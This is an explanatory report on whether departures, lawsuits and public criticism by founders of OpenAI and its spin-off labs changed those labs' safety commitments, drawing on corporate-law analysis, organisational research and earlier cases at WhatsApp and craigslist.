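# How founders' departures and public disputes have changed AI labs' safety commitments

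## Which people, companies and promises are at issue?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its former leaders have since started four of its competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Some of them said that OpenAI had drifted from safety or from its founding purpose, and one, Elon Musk, sued it. Over the same years, the laboratories made public promises about how they would build AI. It is harder to establish whether the founders' quarrels changed those promises than to show that they quarrelled, because those years also brought enormous computing costs, new competitors and reviews by two state attorneys general.

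A safety commitment is any stated promise that limits how a laboratory develops or releases AI. A founder is someone who started a laboratory, and an early leader is someone who held a senior post in its first years. This report calls people who joined later employees.

### The laboratories and who left which

OpenAI had eleven founders. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) named Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and seven other founding members, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a small part of it in the next few years. Musk put in $38 million, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in February 2018. Fortune (2024) reported that three of the eleven founders remained by August 2024.

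Anthropic grew out of the first large group departure from OpenAI. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, a vice president, was leaving. He was an early leader but not one of OpenAI's eleven founders. His sister Daniela Amodei and several researchers, including Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann, left around the same time. Most of the group went on to Anthropic, founded in 2021.

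Musk launched xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders recruited from Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. By 28 March, all eleven had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior colleague, resigned from OpenAI within hours of each other in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, saw their exits as a worrying sign for the company's safety work. A month later Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence. They promised that its safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. That promise has not been tested yet. The company has raised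 about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, but in more than two years it has released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

Thinking Machines Lab is the company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's eleven founders, left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in August 2024 and then left Anthropic for Thinking Machines. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* traces these moves through his farewell notes.

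Google DeepMind is older than OpenAI and did not grow out of it. It belongs to Google, so its founders have had a corporate parent to bargain with, whereas OpenAI's founders had a charity's board. DeepMind still shares a small labour market with the other labs. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's first chief engineer, had worked there, for example.

### OpenAI's legal form, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has had three legal forms, and much of the quarrelling has been about the passage from one to the next.

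- December 2015: a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- March 2019: a nonprofit in control of a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit.
- 28 October 2025: a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the old nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation. Ordinary stock replaced the capped returns.

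People who agree on these dates disagree about whether the nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI maintains in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has governed and controlled the for-profit throughout. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) accept that the nonprofit kept formal governance in 2019 but argue that the commercial subsidiary became the real decision-maker.

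### Promises in a legal structure

A laboratory can build a promise into its control structure. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board appoints and can remove the directors of a business, even if the charity doesn't own most of it. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the 2025 restructuring closed, and it appoints every director through special voting rights. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, those rights last as long as the Foundation holds Class N shares.

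The value of such control depends on whether the charity's board ever overrules the business. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, so the episode supports Weissman's view about as much as it undermines it. The Foundation's directors have the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors, but under the 2025 arrangement nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be removing themselves.

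A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, sets these rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors of an ordinary company can get into trouble for putting a mission ahead of the share price, but this form largely protects them from that risk. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to maximise shareholder value when control changes hands, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains. The board of MPower Financing, a student lender, had approved a deal that raised two creditors'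 combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued because the board had not sought the best price.

The form does much less to compel directors to serve the mission. Directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. This standard protects a board that favours profit as much as one that favours safety. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the stated benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and the mission, and in an unlisted company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. For OpenAI, that would be about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation the Associated Press gave in May 2026. In a listed company the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so a stock-market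 listing would let far more shareholders sue.

The state attorney general enforces a Delaware nonprofit's charitable obligations on behalf of its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has an additional body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects a majority of its board. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version of its corporate papers commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replace this with humanity's "long term benefit". Both wordings are so loose that it is hard to think of a model release that one would forbid and the other allow.

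### Promises in policies, pledges and contracts

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a lab's published policy on which safeguards a model must have if it has dangerous capabilities. It can be far more specific than a corporate purpose, but the lab can rewrite its framework.

Other promises commit a lab to giving safety work a certain amount of money, computing power or staff. OpenAI made such a commitment in 2023 when it set up its Preparedness team to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. These promises are the hardest to follow from outside, because a company can weaken them without amending any document. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work without announcing it publicly.

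Contracts can also contain promises. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company, every employee and investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a large box at the top of the paperwork. A non-disparagement clause, however, can work against safety commitments. It forbids former employees to criticise the company, so it may silence the people best placed to notice broken promises.

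### Leaving, suing and criticising

Founders have fought these disputes in three ways, each of which affects a laboratory differently. One is to leave. A founder who leaves gives up a vote or a voice inside and may take colleagues along. The departure can weaken the founder's side of the argument, frighten the laboratory into concessions, or have no effect. Not every departure is a protest over safety. When Musk left OpenAI's board, the company said he had a conflict of interest because Tesla, his car maker, was becoming interested in AI, according to Fortune (2019). Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the performance of its models.

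A lawsuit can force a change only if the court considers the merits of the case. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and remove Altman from the board. After a three-week trial in May 2026, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Murray and Andhov stress that the ruling was about timing and left open whether OpenAI had strayed from its purpose.

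Public criticism has an effect only when staff, regulators, customers or legislators take it up. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati used a public appearance in June 2026, her first in 18 months, to argue that AI has too few structural checks and to preview her company's new product. Critics often have a commercial interest of this kind. Musk left OpenAI, criticised it and sued it, but he also started a competitor, xAI, which let OpenAI dismiss his case as an attempt to help that company. A rival's complaint may still be correct, but its motive is harder to judge.

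### Four tests of whether a dispute changed a commitment

1. Did the text or the structure change?
2. Did the change follow the dispute closely?
3. Did a decision-maker, a court or a document attribute the change to the dispute?
4. Is the change still in force in December 2026?

Checking the wording of a promise requires dated copies. OpenAI's founding announcement on the company's website expresses the belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the announcement, includes a copy of the press release in which the phrase is "as is possible safely". Comparing the two versions doesn't show who dropped "safely", when, or whether they meant anything by it. But someone relying only on the company's page would conclude that the sentence never had a safety condition.

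Most claims of influence require events to be close in time, but timing alone proves little. Musk cut his funding and left OpenAI's board in early 2018, and thirteen months later OpenAI created a capped-profit company to bring in outside investors. Fortune listed the loss of Musk's money as one pressure on OpenAI and the price of computing as another, since OpenAI paid market rates while its corporate rivals owned their own data centres. OpenAI said it made the change because it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It would have needed that money even if Musk had stayed, although he might have provided some of it.

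The order of events is also uncertain. When OpenAI launched its for-profit arm, the company's Jack Clark told TechCrunch that it had been discussing the plan with everyone involved "for more than a year". By that account the talks began in early 2018 or before, so the plan may have helped to drive Musk out, rather than resulting from his departure as the usual story has it.

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was working exclusively on new technology, not on commercial products. It launched its first commercial product in 2020, and Amodei left at the end of that year. His departure cannot have caused the move into products, but may well have been partly a result of it.

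An explanation from someone in a position to know why a company changed course is better evidence than the timing of the change, but it still needs scrutiny. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and the company later abandoned that part. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, a wire report carried by Audacy, traces the restructuring to Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. The two accounts are compatible because the wire report explains why OpenAI began restructuring, while the department explains why it kept the nonprofit's oversight. Jennings had an interest in taking the credit. Her announcement does not mention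 Musk or any other founder, which is some evidence that their objections were not decisive, but officials seldom list everyone who influenced them.

The last test matters because a laboratory can make a concession at the height of a dispute and quietly withdraw it once attention has moved on. It also covers changes that are still in force but may not last, such as the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group, which dates from October 2025. In June 2026 the company filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock-market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). After a listing, the Foundation would have to use its powers under the scrutiny of public shareholders who had invested for a return.

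## What does research on other organisations predict when leaders leave or protest?

There are too few AI laboratories to show what usually happens to an organisation's promises when its leaders quarrel and leave. Car makers, chip companies, law firms and governments have been losing leaders for much longer, and researchers have studied what followed. They mostly looked at profit, survival or policy, so their results apply only indirectly to promises about safety. The economist Albert Hirschman's argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is a good place to start.

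### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman began with an organisation that is getting worse for reasons its managers could fix. Its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. For example, parents unhappy with a state school can take their children elsewhere or complain to the head teacher. He thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit.

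When people leave an organisation, its managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is, and the departures lead to improvement only if the managers feel the loss. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries but did not improve, because the state covered its losses and the customers who would have complained most had already gone.

Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first if somewhere better is open to them, and that these same people would have fought hardest to restore it. If every alternative is worse, they have reason to stay longest and complain loudest. By this logic, each new laboratory that promises more caution, as Anthropic did when former OpenAI staff founded it, makes older laboratories more likely to lose their critics.

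Critics who could leave but haven't yet may have more influence, because managers have more reason to listen to someone whose departure would hurt them, provided they believe the threat. In 1986 the Reagan administration announced lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters that he would leave the minute the government told him he was not trusted. According to an account published by Brown University, the White House quickly backed down. Shultz also objected strongly to the administration's secret arms-for-hostages dealings with Iran, but those went ahead.

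In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argues that loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their protests time to work. But too much loyalty makes a threat to leave empty, because managers learn that the critic will never go.

Hirschman also argued that people cannot fully escape an organisation whose output affects everyone by leaving it. A researcher who leaves a laboratory because its models seem dangerous is still exposed to those models, whereas a customer who switches to another brand of car no longer has to care about the old one. Hirschman thought that exit in such cases made most sense as a resignation in protest, after which the leaver goes on fighting the organisation from outside.

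### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff, 30 of whom put safety first, and 15 of those 30 resign. The safety-first share falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85), although nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, in which the average view shifts because people with one view have left.

Hiring does not easily reverse the drop. If the laboratory recruits 15 replacements and 30% of them put safety first, the share of staff who do so recovers only to 19.5%. All 15 would have to put safety first for it to return to 30%. The departures might persuade some of the people who stayed, but without new hires, 11 of the 70 who don't put safety first would have to change their minds to bring the share back to 30%.

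Outside pressure could offset the loss of safety-first employees without changing anyone's mind. Suppose dropping a safeguard would save the laboratory $20 million, and managers expect each safety-first employee to cost them $1 million in delays, arguments and possible resignations if they drop it. With 30 such employees, the expected cost is $30 million, so managers keep the safeguard. If 15 of them leave, the expected cost falls to $15 million and managers drop it. But if those who left explain why publicly, and the response from customers and regulators adds more than $5 million to the expected cost, managers keep the safeguard.

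The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real disputes. A concession won through outside pressure is likely to last only as long as outsiders stay interested, because the staff is still lopsided. A leaver who says nothing adds no outside pressure, so a non-disparagement clause can remove this remedy while leaving the selection effect in place.

### Why leaders leave to start competitors

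*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) examines companies founded by people who had left another firm in the same industry. It draws on statistical studies of several industries and compiles short histories of 30 prominent spin-offs, nine in early American car making, 13 in Silicon Valley semiconductors and eight in lasers. Many of the founders had been senior managers or engineers who failed to persuade their employer to pursue an idea. For example, a research manager at Spectra-Physics wanted to miniaturise a laser used in scanners. The company declined, so he left and co-founded Uniphase, whose smaller laser made hand-held scanners possible.

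Their model predicts when a disagreement will lead a manager to leave. A firm chooses a strategy, x, that it hopes is close to the best strategy, θ, which is unknown. The firm's value is A − (θ − x)², where A is its value under the best strategy. Each manager has an opinion about θ, and the firm adopts an average of these opinions, weighted by each manager's influence. If a manager's preferred strategy differs from the firm's by Δ, that manager believes the firm would be worth Δ² more under the preferred strategy. The manager leaves once Δ² reaches k, the cost of setting up a new firm.

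Say a manager has a half share of the influence over her firm's strategy and prefers a strategy four units away from the one her colleagues all prefer. The firm settles halfway, so Δ is 2 and Δ² is 4. If k is 5, she stays. A new chief executive then cuts her share to a quarter. The firm's strategy is now three units from hers, so Δ² is 9 and she leaves, though her opinion hasn't changed. This fits the statistical pattern that spin-offs become more common around acquisitions and changes of chief executive, particularly when the new chief executive comes from outside.

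The model cannot show that people who leave are right, because Klepper and Thompson assume that some managers have better information which their colleagues fail to recognise. They acknowledge that this virtually builds in the spin-offs' superior performance. They also assume that managers report their opinions honestly, and they ignore the competition that a spin-off creates for its parent. The model therefore excludes the bargaining Hirschman describes, in which a critic gains influence by threatening to leave.

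Most such models treat the person who leaves as the one with the new idea, but founders who leave an AI laboratory over its mission usually say that the laboratory changed and they didn't. Thompson and Chen's *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* allows for this with a model in which managers may leave to continue with an old technology that their firm is giving up.

Evidence from young technology companies also suggests that a change of direction can drive out senior employees. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) analysed high-technology start-ups whose leaders had changed the company's employment model, meaning its basic approach to hiring, managing and keeping staff. The changes increased turnover, which hurt later performance. Turnover was concentrated among the most senior employees, a pattern that Baron and colleagues call "old guard disenchantment".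 The study grew out of research on Silicon Valley firms. An earlier paper, *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), described the employment models of 100 of these firms in their first decade.

If AI labs behave similarly, they will probably have weakened some of their promises before their founders leave. Promises broken by that point would then be evidence of why the founders left, but little evidence of what effect their departures had.

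### What the old firm loses

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, measured the damage to law firms whose lawyers left to found new ones. He used annual directories to trace 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, 137 of them founded by lawyers from other local firms. He counted a firm as failed when it disappeared from the directory or shrank to a single lawyer, and he compared failure rates after allowing for size, age, competition and ordinary departures.

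When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the old firm's risk of failure rose more than fourfold at first. The risk then declined slowly, and the estimates imply that it was still about double after seven years. Losing a name partner, someone whose name is part of the firm's name, especially raised the risk. Competition from the new firm also raised it. The old firm's failure rate was about 1.5 times as high if the two firms shared up to a quarter of their practice areas, and about seven times as high if they shared more than half.

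These results probably overstate the harm that a leader's departure would do to a large AI laboratory. The typical firm in the sample had about four partners, so one departure could remove a quarter of its leadership and that partner's clients. It is also uncertain whether departures cause a firm's decline, because a partner who sees trouble coming has good reason to set up elsewhere. Klepper and Thompson found that pattern at Olds Motor Works and Fairchild Semiconductor, which both started as leaders of their industries but were in decline when most of their spin-offs were founded.

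Research on replacing founders gives less reason to expect harm to the firm they leave. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) found that venture-backed start-ups that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't. But this simple comparison doesn't show that replacement caused the worse performance. As Ewens and Marx explain on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, founders may leave because they think the start-up's prospects are dim.

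To get round this, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining or founding a competitor. The changes altered the supply of outside executives, and so how easily a start-up could replace a founder, for reasons unrelated to that start-up's prospects. Using only this variation, they found that replacing founders improved start-ups' performance. The method relies on the demanding assumption that the laws affected start-ups' results only through founder replacement, when the same laws also influence whether other staff leave for competitors.

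Danish evidence is more mixed. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) examined 4,172 start-ups and found that those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. The proposed explanation is that founders are replaced when their ability doesn't match the quality of the business, which makes replacement more likely at both the worst and the best firms. The mismatch can run either way, so the new manager is sometimes abler than the founder and sometimes weaker.

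*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) examined survival, stock-market listings and financial valuations among young Silicon Valley firms that had replaced a founding chief executive with an outsider or changed the founders' employment model. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), a new leader did not by itself significantly raise the failure rate, though growth in value slowed for a time. Changing the employment model did more harm, and the effect of a transition depended on whether the original model survived it. A founder's departure might therefore matter less for safety promises than whether the laboratory had already turned those promises into rules and habits that others could maintain.

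### What the new firm takes with it

Klepper and Thompson report that spin-offs outperformed other new companies in most of the industries studied. Good firms also had more and better spin-offs. In Phillips' study of law firms, those with founders from other local firms were less likely to fail in their first six years than those whose founders were new to the area. Among the spin-offs, those started by name partners had less than half the failure rate of those started by associates, the most junior lawyers, although this advantage shrank when the firm the founders had left was large.

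Founders bring clients, contacts, knowledge and habits from their old firms. Law firms founded by name partners resembled the old firm more closely than other spin-offs did, in both the work they took on and the number of associates per partner. Some inherited habits were harmful. Spin-offs from firms that had recently failed were more than twice as likely to fail as other spin-offs. Phillips suggests that senior lawyers from large firms were most likely to carry over routines that did not suit a small one.

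A founder who leaves in protest may reject one decision and copy almost everything else. In an AI laboratory, that could include the assumption that safety research needs the largest models, heavy reliance on outside capital, or a habit of launching products quickly. Research on inheritance suggests that a new laboratory will differ from the old one mainly on the points its founders argued about.

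Competitors may copy the new firm. Klepper and Thompson think other companies, including the parent, will inevitably imitate successful spin-offs, but their model does not include imitation. They are also writing about ideas that sell, and a competitor has much less reason to copy a promise to delay a product than to copy a smaller laser.

### Leaving quietly or in public

Government officials usually cannot start a rival government, so their departures are a better test of what protest achieves on its own. The main study is *Resignation in Protest* (1975), in which the political scientists Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined American officials who disagreed deeply with their government's policies, including some who resigned and made their disagreement public. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) concludes from the book that anyone who wants another senior job in Washington should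 not resign in protest.

Weisband and Franck, quoted in The Nation, blamed officials' silence on a political culture that rewards "group loyalty rather than individual accountability". According to the magazine, in 1946 Dean Acheson, a future secretary of state, could name only two people in public life who had resigned over a matter of conscience. When officials leave silently, Hirschman's mechanism is weaker because the government loses the critic and the public never learns what the criticism was.

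Public resignations have since become less rare, at least below the top ranks. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the campaign group CREW, counts 72 American officials who did so, including 21 technologists who left the same government service on the same day with a joint letter. CREW describes the lost expertise as a serious blow to government. This loss is another example of the selection effect, which occurs whether or not the letter changes anything.

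Some scholars doubt that the public benefit outweighs this cost. Feaver (2017) argues in *A Cure Worse Than Most Diseases* that advocates of protest resignations by military officers exaggerate the benefits and understate the harm. Officers can already give advice through the chain of command, he writes, and a public resignation risks a crisis between the military and elected leaders. His argument depends partly on the principle that elected civilians should have the last word, so it is weaker for a private company, whose managers are not elected by the public. His point about internal advice still applies where managers listen to it.

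### Rival predictions

Taken together, the theories support opposite predictions at each level.

| | Safety promises weaken | Safety promises strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Old laboratory | The strongest critics leave, and those who remain object less | Managers make concessions to prevent further departures or bad publicity |
| New laboratory | Founders copy the old laboratory's habits and need money to compete | Founders write down the promises they thought the old laboratory was abandoning |
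| Industry | Another competitor increases the pressure to release models quickly | Competitors copy safeguards that attract customers or staff |

The timing of a change can help tell these explanations apart. If the threat of exit works, concessions should come while the critics are still inside. If the selection effect dominates, promises should weaken after the critics leave, perhaps gradually as managers find that fewer people object. If outside pressure works, concessions should come soon after public criticism, and they may fade with the publicity. If the founders left because the laboratory had already changed course, promises should weaken before the departures. Several of these can happen in the same dispute. For example, a laboratory might weaken a promise, provoke a resignation and then partly restore the promise under public pressure.

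### From profit and politics to safety

The business studies are most reliable on whether companies survive and grow, which matters only indirectly here. A laboratory can prosper after dropping a safety promise, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Ewens and Marx's result could even be misleading on safety. If a founder was defending a costly promise, replacing that founder might improve the company's performance because the company dropped the promise too. A spin-off's success is also hard to interpret, since investors may be rewarding its caution, its technology or its speed.

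The findings on inheritance and turnover apply better to AI labs. They describe how people take habits from one organisation to another and why long-serving staff leave when an organisation changes, and neither process depends on what the firm sells. But a lab's commitment to safety is harder to observe than a law firm's routines, because it can weaken while the written policy stays the same.

The political evidence needs adjusting because leaving an AI lab can do less harm to a leader's career than leaving government. An official who resigns in protest may never hold high office again, whereas several of OpenAI's former leaders went on to run well-funded companies. Departures should therefore be more common at AI labs than in governments, and each is weaker evidence that the person made a sacrifice for principle. The employees who resigned in protest in 2024 and 2026 are more like the officials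 Weisband and Franck studied if they gave up pay or shares and had no company of their own to promote.

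## What happened to founders' promises in earlier technology companies?

Long before AI labs existed, technology founders made promises about advertising, privacy, free listings, road testing and the running of shared software. Enough time has passed to see what happened to those promises. Only the road tests involved physical danger, so these cases are better evidence of how well promises last than of safety itself.

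### WhatsApp

Jan Koum and Brian Acton started the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009 after leaving Yahoo, where their work had included selling advertisements. They refused to run ads on WhatsApp and charged users $1 a year after a free first year, according to Fortune (2025). Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", according to their investor Sequoia Capital.

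The promise was also about privacy. In a 2012 blog post quoted by Gruber (2025), Koum complained that companies that sell ads have engineers who spend their days collecting and mining personal data. WhatsApp was still showing new users a link to the post when Facebook agreed to buy the company for $19 billion in February 2014 (Mother Jones, *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message*, 2014). A month later, Koum assured users that the company's values and beliefs would not change (The Next Web, *WhatsApp reiterates Facebook purchase will not affect user privacy*, 2014).

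Acton later said that he could not refuse the sale because he held a minority stake and had investors to consider. In remarks at Stanford that Fortune (2019) reported, he also said that the founders' model of charging each user $1 a year would bring in $1 billion a year from a billion users, but Facebook wanted several times that. At $1 billion a year, the fees would have taken 19 years to cover the purchase price, even if WhatsApp had cost nothing to run.

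The promise began to weaken while both founders were still there. In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped the fee, partly because many of its nearly one billion users had no bank card, as Fortune (2016) reported. That may have been a good reason, but the fee had made advertising unnecessary. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share user data with Facebook. Griffin (2016), in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, compared the decision with an old blog post in which Koum had explained what was wrong with such a step.

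Acton left in September 2017, a year before the last of his Facebook shares were due, and gave up about $850 million. He reportedly objected to a plan for targeted advertisements in Status, WhatsApp's feature for disappearing photos and videos, according to PhoneArena's *What led WhatsApp's co-founder to leave Facebook last year*. He said nothing about his reasons for ten months, apart from a message in March 2018 urging people to delete Facebook. Then, in a Forbes interview summarised by the security company Sophos, he said that Facebook wanted to do things he didn't, so it was better to get out of the way. Koum also left in 2018, reportedly after disagreements over privacy and encryption.

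WhatsApp introduced advertisements in its Status feature in June 2025, eleven years after the company's sale and about seven after Koum left. Siegler noticed that Koum's post against advertising was still on the company's blog. He thought it debatable whether WhatsApp had broken any agreement, but had no doubt that it had abandoned the spirit of the early company.

The founders' departures look more like a result of the broken promise than a cause of it, since the fee had gone and the data sharing had started before either man left. Their departures also did not prevent the advertisements, which Facebook eventually put in the feature Acton had reportedly objected to. Bad publicity may have made Facebook cautious during the seven-year gap, but it is equally possible that Facebook was in no hurry because it was earning plenty elsewhere.

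Encryption fared better, and personal messages were still encrypted when the advertisements arrived. In April 2016 WhatsApp had finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone other than the sender and recipient, even WhatsApp, from reading a message. Facebook later questioned the encryption, according to *Old But Gold*, a repost of Forbes' summary of the Acton interview, but that is thin evidence of a serious threat.

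Acton also funded the founders' original idea elsewhere, putting $50 million into the new Signal Foundation in February 2018. The nonprofit supports the messaging app Signal, whose developers designed the encryption protocol that WhatsApp uses. Signal carries no advertisements and has no shareholders who could sell it to a company that wants to add them. But WhatsApp users benefit from this only if they switch to Signal and persuade their friends to switch too.

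### Craigslist

Craig Newmark started craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. It became the most used classified advertising site in the United States, although it charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and flat listings in New York. Chandler (2010), the judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, found that craigslist largely ran as a community service. It had about 34 employees, sold no advertising space and made no great effort to maximise its profits. But *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* (2012), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the company had never written these values into its charter.

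In 1999 Newmark gave an employee, Philip Knowlton, a minority stake to protect this culture in case Newmark himself one day went "middle-aged crazy". He assumed that the shares had only symbolic value, but they eventually became a threat to the culture. By 2002 Knowlton was demanding that the company charge for more of the site, and in 2003 his lawyer raised the possibility of selling the stake to a competitor.

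In August 2004 eBay bought the stake, 28.4% of craigslist, for $32 million. Knowlton received half of the money, and Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the chief executive, received $8 million each. Newmark and Buckmaster kept the other 71.6% of the shares and two of the three board seats.

eBay hoped to buy the rest of the company, and some of its executives also wanted to learn the "secret sauce" of craigslist's success. Newmark and Buckmaster ignored most of its suggestions. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site, Kijiji, in 220 American cities. Its contract with craigslist allowed this, but Chandler described evidence that eBay staff had used craigslist's confidential figures in developing and expanding Kijiji. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares back. Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, refused and offered to buy everyone else's.

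On 1 January 2008, after six months of discussions with lawyers, Newmark and Buckmaster approved three defences.

- A rights plan, or "poison pill". If eBay acquired even another 0.01% of the company, or a newcomer acquired 15%, shareholders' rights to buy new shares at almost no cost would take effect. eBay could no longer sell its stake as a single block.
- A staggered board. Shareholders would elect one of the three directors each year instead of all three together.
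- A share offer. Shareholders would receive one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist first refusal in a future sale. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, but eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

The staggered board and the share offer each removed eBay's power to choose a director. Each craigslist share carried one vote per open seat, and a shareholder could give all those votes to one candidate. With three seats open, eBay's 28.4% stake gave it 85.2 votes for every 100 shares in the company. The other shareholders had 214.8, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay's candidate was certain to win a seat. The share offer reduced eBay's stake to 24.9%, which gave it 74.7 votes, while the others could give 75.1 to each of three candidates. The staggered board left only one seat open at each election, and the majority would win that seat even if eBay still held 28.4%.

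eBay sued, and in September 2010 Chandler cancelled the rights plan and the share offer. He let the staggered board stand, as the law firm summary Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains. He examined the share offer most strictly, because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and profited from it as shareholders. He was most lenient about the staggered board, since the two men would control the company with or without it.

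To justify the rights plan, the directors had to identify a genuine threat to a proper corporate interest and show that their response was reasonable. They argued that when they died their heirs might sell to eBay, which would then abandon craigslist's public-service culture. Chandler did not accept that such a culture existed in any sense the law protected. In his view, giving away a service to attract customers was a sales tactic. He found that the directors' real purpose was to punish eBay for competing with them. He added that the plan would not have protected the culture anyway. The two men could keep the site as it was for as long as they held the majority, whoever owned eBay's shares.

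The case is now famous for a broader statement by Chandler. He wrote that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation had to promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." They therefore could not use a rights plan to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth.

*Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* accepts the result but criticises this reasoning. If later courts applied the statement literally, they would have to reject a social purpose even if the founders had written it into the charter and every investor had agreed. The comment argues that maximising shareholder value should at most be a default that companies can replace.

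The ruling was narrower in practice. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for anything, and he acknowledged that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected. He also confirmed that courts normally accept a board's rational judgement that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular company culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they had barely tried to make that argument.

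Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster kept control of craigslist and ran the site as before. In June 2015 eBay sold its stake back to craigslist, and the two companies dropped all their lawsuits (Rao, 2015, *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle*). craigslist marked the sale by posting lines from *All's Well That Ends Well* (Associated Press, 2015, *EBay sells stake back to Craigslist, ending legal battles*). The buyback protected the free listings better than the rights plan could have, because it removed the only shareholder that had sued. Most listings are still free.

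### Did the ruling lead to public benefit corporations?

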